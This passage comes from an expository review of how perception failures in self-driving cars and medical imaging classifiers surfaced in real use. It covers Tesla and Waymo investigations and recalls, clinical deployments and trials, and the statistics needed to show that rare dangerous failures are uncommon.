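Only FMVSS 127 combines a public pass mark with a legal duty to meet it. Anyone with a test track can check whether a car passes, and a car that hits a pedestrian can't make up for it by doing well on other tests. Medicine has no equivalent, but a regulator could create one by testing every product that detects pneumothorax on the same secret set of X-rays and requiring a minimum sensitivity for large pneumothoraces. This would make products comparable and prevent developers from training on the test images, but the images would need regular replacement as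 scanners and patients change.

Driving regulators could require separate test results for different groups of people, as medical regulators do. For example, NHTSA could add mannequins in wheelchairs or in reflective clothing to the FMVSS 127 tests, which would be easier than reproducing every kind of weather.

None of these regulators, standards or safety ratings requires a company to show before sale that its product's rate of dangerous perception errors is below a set limit. The documents that address rare hazards most directly, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, let the developer propose and defend the limit. Regulators therefore rely heavily on what companies and users report after a product is in use. A collision, which leaves damage and often sensor recordings, is more likely to be reported than a missed pneumothorax, which may go unnoticed unless a doctor orders another scan.

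## Which failures and successes appeared on public roads and in clinics?

Defect investigations, recalls, crash statistics and clinical trials now cover several years of everyday use of automated cars and medical classifiers. These records describe whole systems, so a crash or a missed diagnosis doesn't by itself show that perception failed. A car may detect an obstacle but respond badly, or a clinic may be unable to take photographs that the software accepts.

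### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when poor visibility degrades the camera images and to warn the driver, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

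NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and by March 2026 it had identified nine. One killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no warning until immediately before impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

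FSD therefore missed vehicles and also failed to warn drivers early enough to compensate. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and brake travels 69 metres before the car starts to slow, so a warning one second before impact comes too late.

Tesla started work on better detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

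In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. It now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, up from about 2.4 million in the first phase. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove in low visibility. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

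On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the evidence that a good benchmark would provide. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers two versions of the visibility software. For each, NHTSA requested the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, the alarm threshold, and the number of fog, glare and dust cases in the training and test data. The counts matter because such conditions are rare, so overall accuracy would reveal little.

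NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It asks about changes that reduced unnecessary braking, since fewer false alarms can mean more missed detections. Tesla must also explain why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

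Tesla's public claims about FSD are more confident than the crash record supports. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. A year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that drivers must supervise FSD and that it doesn't make the car autonomous.

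Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In September, the Vietnamese news site Soha, in *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* ("Many Tesla drivers doze off and leave the driving to the car"), still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis. The public may never learn the error counts because, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction.

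The corruption benchmarks described earlier could have shown that cameras lose objects in fog, but the sunlight that Dong and colleagues simulated was probably too mild to reveal problems with glare. Out-of-distribution tests more closely resemble Tesla's warning system, but Schmidt and colleagues' method assessed images one at a time. To expose Tesla's problem, testers would have to drive a car towards a stationary vehicle in low sun or dust and record how many seconds before impact the warning came.

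### Construction zones

Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar. They have no driver to warn, so their software must both recognise a hazard and choose a response. Waymo's recall reports show that it can be hard for outsiders to tell which step failed.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

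It is less clear whether perception failed on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The cars may have detected the cones correctly and still driven between them to avoid another hazard, or they may have detected individual cones without recognising that together they closed the lane. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a passenger in another incident that month described construction signs and lights ahead as the car sped up. His account suggests that a person could recognise the zone, but it doesn't show what the software detected.

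Seven cars misread roadworks in the same way on one day because they ran the same software. Human drivers also misread roadworks, but their errors vary more. A defect in shared software can affect every car that meets the same scene until the company changes the software or withdraws the fleet.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for an update that made them better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. But in November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that its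 cars handle such situations safely.

Waymo points out that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It has also stopped carrying freeway passengers in its other markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The new incidents show that the June update was insufficient, but not whether recognition or priorities still need work, since the update changed both.

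Ordinary detection scores would probably have missed this problem. nuScenes scores traffic cones and barriers as separate classes, so a detector that puts a box around every cone gets full marks even if the planner drives between them. ExceptionDrive is a better match because its hazards include blocked lanes, but it would need freeway recordings. With these, its paired scenes could also distinguish between Waymo's two explanations. If a car enters the closed lane only when the tester adds another hazard beside it, the fault is in how the car prioritizes hazards, but if it enters either way, it more likely failed to recognize the closure.

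### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

This looks like a failure to act, since the car detected the water and kept going, but the word "potentially" leaves some doubt. The surface of a flood doesn't reveal its depth, and the software may have estimated that the car could probably get through. In that case perception contributed to the error by providing too little information about depth for a safe decision. A cautious planner should still have stopped, as a driver should when they can't tell how deep the water is.

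Waymo first responded on the day of the incident by tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps. These changes narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are meant to drive themselves. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the final remedy was still in development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). CBS News reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

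None of the weather benchmarks described earlier would have tested this decision. They test whether a system can detect other road users in rain, but here the water itself was the hazard. Cityscapes has no class for water, so a segmentation network could get a good score for labelling a flooded street as road. A suitable test would include water of known depth and fail any system that tried to cross water deeper than a safe limit.

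### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo found the defect in how its cars responded to the bus. They had stopped or were stopping for it, but drove on when the software calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule against blocking such vehicles was old, but according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it caused trouble only after an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicts other road users' behaviour. Waymo corrected the software in November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew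 of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software seems to have been uncertain about what it had detected, and requesting help was reasonable. The assistant's wrong answer then led the car to pass the bus illegally. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

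In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The causes may include the original fault or wrong answers from remote assistants.

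| | What the software recognised | What went wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility | Degraded vision late or not at all | The driver got little or no warning |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Not the closure signs | The cars entered the construction zones |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones | Unclear | The cars drove between the cones |
| Waymo, San Antonio flood | Possibly impassable water | The car slowed but didn't stop |
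| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | Enough to stop or start stopping | The cars drove on too soon |
| Waymo, Austin in January 2026 | A possible school bus, without certainty | A remote assistant gave the wrong answer |

Public datasets could not have revealed the school bus fault of 2025. Argoverse 2 has a class for school buses, but detectors are scored on whether they place the box correctly, regardless of what the car does afterwards. The dataset's short scenes may also end before the bus moves off. A simulation in which the bus keeps its stop arm out for a minute would have been a better test, particularly if Waymo had repeated it after the August release. The Austin case would also require testing the remote assistants with the same images and under the same time pressure.

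### Waymo's crash rates

These failures occurred in a fleet that appears to crash much less often than human drivers. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). It compares Waymo's crash rates on driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with estimated human rates in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer between vehicles at intersections.

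Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but the company's crash reports to NHTSA are public, so others can check the counts. The human crash rate is a greater difficulty because people don't report some injury crashes to the police. The researchers raised that rate on the assumption that records omit about a third of injury crashes. Without this correction, the 92% reduction for pedestrians would still be about 88%.

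The estimate for serious injuries is less certain because they are rare. Waymo's rate was 85% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%. The study covers far too few miles to establish an effect on deaths. Its data come from before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in 2025, so they give no evidence about the roads from which California has now barred the company. Later software may be better or worse than the versions in the study, as the school bus fault shows.

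Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

A low average rate is compatible with a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that a fleet has one-fifth of the human crash rate on ordinary roads but 100 times the human rate on one mile in every 10,000. If human drivers crash equally often on both kinds of road, the fleet's overall rate is

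0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.21

or 21% of the human rate. The dangerous mile barely changes the result. Hidden stratification causes the same problem in medicine. Crash statistics also exclude dangerous behaviour that happens to end without contact. None of the construction-zone entries and school bus violations in Waymo's recall reports involved a collision, so they left no trace in the crash rate.

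No public benchmark could have predicted these rates, because leaderboards rank research detectors and Waymo's record also depends on its planner, maps, remote assistants and choice of roads.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's classifier for diabetic retinopathy had excellent test results before it reached patients. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied its use in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019, and published their findings in 2020 as *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Before the clinics had the software, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an eye specialist, whose answer could take weeks. The software was supposed to give a result within minutes.

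During the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. The photographs must be taken in a dark room because the pupil shrinks in bright light, but most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly. Nurses were also under pressure to screen many patients quickly. Some rejected photographs had only a small blur or dark area, and the nurses believed a person could have read them.

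Refusing to grade a doubtful image is a sensible precaution, because a patient wrongly told they have no disease could lose their sight. But the study's rules required a specialist referral for patients with ungradable images, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. For this reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the clinics had to upload each image for analysis.

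Part of this was predictable. Gulshan and colleagues had calculated the classifier's accuracy on images that doctors considered gradable, so their AUROC of 0.99 didn't measure how often a clinic would get a result. An artificial fault test such as MedMNIST-C could have shown how dark or blurred images affect accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often images are rejected. Testing a few hundred consecutive photographs from the Thai clinics before launch would have revealed the rejection rate. Discovering the burden on patients would have required talking to nurses or watching them work.

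The classifier remained accurate in Thailand. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) reported on 7,651 patients in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. For disease that threatened sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. Of the patients screened, 31.5% needed a referral because of disease, poor images or weak eyesight. The software read usable photographs at least as well as the specialists did, but the programme still depended on good photographs and on specialists to treat the patients it referred.

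### Results that did not carry over

Other classifiers did lose accuracy at new hospitals. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. Seventy performed worse on the outside data, and 21, about a quarter of the total, dropped by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Journals may be less likely to publish disappointing results, so the true share could be higher.

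Products already in clinical use can also perform poorly. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven of them on 311,604 retinal photographs from US veterans, in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*. Measured against the veterans' original diagnoses, the products' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. Some of those diagnoses were certainly wrong, but the study used the same diagnoses to assess all seven products, so diagnostic errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

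*Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports a Danish comparison of four products on X-rays from 2,040 patients. Sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%. Small findings were harder to detect, as they were for CXR-AID in Tokyo. For airspace disease, which includes consolidation, specificity was 85% to 96% on X-rays with at most one finding, but only 27% to 69% on those with four or more. Hospital patients often have several conditions at once, so a test set of healthy people and patients with a single disease would greatly understate the number of false alarms.

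Benchmarks that test models on data from a second hospital, such as BenchMD and Camelyon17-wilds, could have shown developers that a high internal score might not hold elsewhere. How far a particular product's performance would drop in Seattle or Copenhagen depends on local equipment, patients and labels, so these benchmarks could not have predicted it.

### A successful trial in breast screening

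The strongest evidence that a perception system can help in everyday use comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Swedish screening. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

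The trial mainly compared how many interval cancers each method left. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a negative screening result and the next appointment, so they include tumours that the radiologists missed and others that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*. The table also includes workload figures from an earlier paper on the trial.

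| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that these cancers became rarer. It showed that the new method was not appreciably worse by this measure, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

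The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional tumours may have grown so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, so they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The extra detections can save lives if the cancers were dangerous, but treating harmless ones only hurts patients. Longer follow-up could help show how many were of each kind.

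MASAI also tested one product with one make of mammography machine and experienced Swedish radiologists, so another hospital can't assume the same result. Its great advantage over the accuracy studies described earlier is that it randomly assigned women to the two methods and followed them afterwards. Later diagnoses revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed at screening.

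A benchmark could have predicted part of this success. Researchers can run the software on old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known and count the cancers it scores highly, including those that radiologists missed at the time. But stored images can't show whether a radiologist would have trusted the software, or whether one radiologist using it would have done as well as two without it.

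## How much testing would show that a dangerous failure is rare?

Even with more than 100,000 women, MASAI was too small to establish whether the software made interval cancers rarer. The rarer a failure is, the more cases a test needs, and a short calculation gives the minimum number.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value at which

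(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. That is about 1% after 300 cases and about 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation works well from about 30 cases. For ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

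One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A tester who expects one failure therefore has to plan for about 470 cases, rather than 300, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule can give a paradoxical result, because the upper bound for a side effect that nobody has seen may be far above its true frequency. A high bound after a small test reflects a lack of data and is not evidence that the system is bad.

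### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars by treating each mile as one trial. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

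without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would need about six weeks, as Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, but then 10,000 cars would be on public roads before anyone knew how safe they were. The Waymo crash study described earlier covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the distance.

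A car safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. With half the human death rate, it would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed for tests that allow some failures.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
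| No failures, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the distance in the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of showing a lower death rate. At 5 billion miles, that chance would be 50%. A car that is only 5% better would need 215 billion miles to have an 80% chance.

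*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates like these for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little for the 5-billion-mile figure, because a fleet driving that far would cause about 43 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock recommend an exact calculation when there are fewer than 30.

The choice of which event to count matters much more. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggests counting crashes, which would reduce the required distance to about a million miles. Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Counting crashes works if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's, but a car that had few minor collisions and sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian while traveling at full speed would look safer than it was.

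Deaths are also not independent, since one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future recommends counting fatal crashes instead. Doing so, with its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, would raise the 275 million miles of testing to roughly 300 million.

Tests for false alarms follow the same logic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, in which an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers have one such collision every 6 million kilometres, a test fleet would have to drive about 18 million kilometres without any unnecessary braking. The requirement is strict, because most unnecessary braking doesn't end in a collision.

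For cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over, the draft standard ISO/TS 5083 suggests about as much test driving as for today's driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual way of deriving the test distance would give an infeasible one. The suggested amount is therefore based more on what companies can do than on what is statistically required.

### Three million X-rays

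In medicine, each patient with the disease is one test of whether the software can find it. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 such patients and no misses. If one patient in 10,000 has the disease, finding 300 would require about 3 million consecutive images. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would need 30 years to collect them. Someone would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for all 3 million to know which patients the software had missed.

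Collecting enough cases is manageable for a more common condition. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, 15,000 consecutive patients will include about 300 cases. But the rule also applies to each subtype separately. If 15 of those 300 patients have a rare form of pneumothorax and the software finds all 15, it could still miss up to 18% of patients with that form.

### Frames, fog and shared software

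The rule of three counts independent trials, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, a tenth of a second later. A standard correction for n frames is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of frames per pedestrian and r is the correlation between frames of the same pedestrian. Take 3,000 frames of ten pedestrians, 300 frames each, with a correlation of 0.9. The effective number is 3,000/270, or about 11. With no misses, the bound on the miss rate is about 24%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would give. Medical datasets with many images of one patient, such as Camelyon17-wilds, have the same weakness.

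Dependence between sensors can be more dangerous, because it undermines the argument for having several. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. A developer could then support that joint rate with about 3,000 encounters without a miss for each sensor, instead of 3 million for the pair.

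Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses 9% of pedestrians, and that in clear air each misses one in 10,000. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about one in 1,000. But the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

0.01 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.000081

plus a negligible amount for clear air. That is about one in 12,000, or 80 times the rate that independence would imply. Even this assumes that the sensors fail independently within the fog. If the same dense patch hides the pedestrian from both, the true figure is higher still.

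Cars that run the same software can also fail together, as Waymo's did in construction zones. Such failures conflict with the assumptions behind the example in ISO 21448. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example uses a Poisson distribution, which requires events to be independent and to occur at a constant average rate. Millions of miles driven without meeting a construction zone provide little evidence of how a fleet would respond to one.

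### Roads, software and diagnoses that change the count

A test must also sample the conditions in which people will use the system. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death but only 0.1% of them in fog, only 275,000 miles are evidence about its safety in fog. The upper bound on its death rate in fog is then about 1,090 per 100 million miles, a thousand times the human average for all conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to compare driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones.

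The human rate is uncertain and also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that official figures omit 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end.

Software changes much faster than that. Koopman points out that every update could invalidate earlier experience, and updates may come weekly. In one week, the fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 42 million miles. If each version needed its own evidence of safety, a week without a death would only show that the death rate was below 7.1 per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

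Discarding all earlier miles would be too strict for an update that only corrects a map, but it is hard to know in advance which results still apply, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

The count also depends on a correct reference standard. Suppose 310 patients have a pneumothorax, but the radiologists who label the X-rays recognise only 300. The software finds the same 300 and misses the other ten. The test records no failures, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, although the true rate is 3.2%. CT scans would reveal the error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a medical study that reports no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

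### Collecting the rare cases on purpose

The simplest way to reduce the number of images needed is to collect rare cases deliberately, which is called enrichment. Instead of using 3 million consecutive X-rays, a developer could collect 300 confirmed cases of the disease from many hospitals. Track tests of cars do the same by moving a mannequin into the car's path in every trial.

Enrichment works only if the collected cases are as difficult as those the system will encounter in use. Cases that everyone overlooked are missing from hospital archives because nobody recorded a diagnosis. Positive cases also can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, which requires testing on healthy patients. If a system raises no false alarms on 300 healthy patients, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 1%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a rate of 1% could still mean 100 false alarms for every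 patient with the disease.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also tests rare situations more often than they occur, but then corrects the result. Each test gets a weight equal to the natural probability of its situation divided by the probability with which the tester chose it:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failed tests) / n

As an example, suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one of every 1,000 encounters. A tester runs 1,000 simulations and makes half of them this kind of scene. Each such scene has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary scene has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the car fails in 20 of the 500 van scenes and in no ordinary scene, the estimate is

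20 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00004

or one failure in 25,000 encounters. With natural sampling, the tester would need about 500,000 simulations to see 20 failures.

This relies on knowing how often each situation occurs. If pedestrians step out from behind vans three times as often as the tester assumed, the estimate for those scenes is a third of what it should be.

A single failure among the 500 ordinary scenes would add 1.998/1,000, or about one in 500, to the estimate. That increase is 50 times the original result. Seeing no failures in these scenes only bounds their failure rate at about 0.6%. The tester has therefore shown that hidden pedestrians rarely cause the car to fail, but not that failures are rare overall. Importance sampling saves effort when testers know the dangerous situations in advance, but perception errors often occur in scenes that look harmless to a person.

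### Simulated traffic that learns to cause crashes

With dozens of vehicles moving for several minutes, nobody can list the dangerous situations by hand. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to choose them. Simulated cars drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. If drivers would do this once in 10,000 such moments and the network does it half of the time, a resulting crash is given a weight of 1/5,000, meaning it counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. When the network intervenes several times before a crash, the weights for each intervention are multiplied together.

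Crashes are so rare that the network would learn almost nothing from ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments in which no manoeuvre could affect the risk of a crash. In one experiment, these made up 99.3% of the time steps.

They tested a simulated automated car on 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway. To estimate its crash rate to within 30%, they needed about 190 million tests in natural traffic, but only 91,000 on average in the learned traffic. The car crashed about once every 310 tests in the learned traffic and once every 6.3 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment, which was limited because the 234 million natural tests produced only about 37 crashes.

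The network can also learn to avoid the crashes it should find. If its training data include no manoeuvres that would cause a particular crash, the estimated crash rate comes out too low. This happened when Feng and colleagues generated the training data with the network's current policy. They fixed the problem by using a separate policy that attempted a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles, where 156 and 117 tests were enough. But the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with its sensors, and the experiments did not vary the weather as a cause of crashes. The method therefore tested how the planner responds to other vehicles, and the reduction in the number of tests doesn't apply to the perception system. Extending the method to perception would require realistic simulated sensor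 data and knowing how often every relevant kind of fog, clothing and dirt occurs in the real world.

Later methods depend on other assumptions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) selects manoeuvres by multiplying how often drivers make them by the chance that they cause a crash. It estimates that chance using a model of human driving instead of the tested car. If a tester chose pedestrian scenes this way, a road worker in reflective clothing would seem to pose little danger, because human drivers easily see such clothing. The test would rarely include the scene that two of the cars failed in Kidd and Spivey's trials.

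The CrashSim method in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) guides simulated traffic using records of real crashes that resemble the current scene. This makes the simulated crashes more realistic, but records of crashes by human drivers are unlikely to include many failures specific to cameras and lidar.

### Splitting a failure into stages

A tester can also divide a rare failure into more common steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 1,000, the detector reports the pedestrian too late in one of 100 such cases, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of ten late detections. The chance of a collision is then one in a million per trip. A tester would need 10 million trips to see about ten collisions directly, but only 11,100 tests to see about ten events at each step: 10,000 trips, 1,000 cases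 of a pedestrian stepping out, and 100 late detections.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a version of this called subset simulation. The software might first find simulated drives in which the car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian, then search from those for drives in which it comes within 2 metres, and finally for collisions.

The new assumption is that each stage starts from the cases the previous one would actually produce. If the detector is late mainly on wet nights, the tester has to measure braking on wet roads. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in half of those cases, but the tester measured one in ten on a dry track. The true collision rate is then five times the calculated one. Errors can also multiply across stages. If three probabilities are each twice their estimates, the true rate is eight times the calculated one.

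Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce test driving and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. None could fully replace driving on real roads. The car supplier Continental funded the research and cooperated on it. Continental would benefit from shorter tests, so the conclusion goes against its interest.

### Probabilistic robustness

The same statistics can describe how a classifier responds to random damage to an image. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the classifier remains correct when a tester changes the image at random:

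PR(x) = probability that f(x + d) = y

where x is the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and d a change that the tester draws from a chosen distribution, up to a maximum size. The chance of misclassification is 1 − PR(x).

Worst-case, or adversarial, robustness instead requires the classifier to be correct for every change to the image up to the maximum size. If three in 100,000 possible changes cause an error, the classifier fails the worst-case test on that image, but its probabilistic robustness there is 99.997%. The worst case matters when an attacker can search for it, while the probability is more informative for a scanner that drifts out of focus.

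A computer draws the random changes to an image independently, so the rule of three applies. If 3,000 changes cause no error, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of misclassification is at most about 0.1% for that image and that distribution of changes. However, testing more changes to the same image can't show how the classifier would handle another patient's image.

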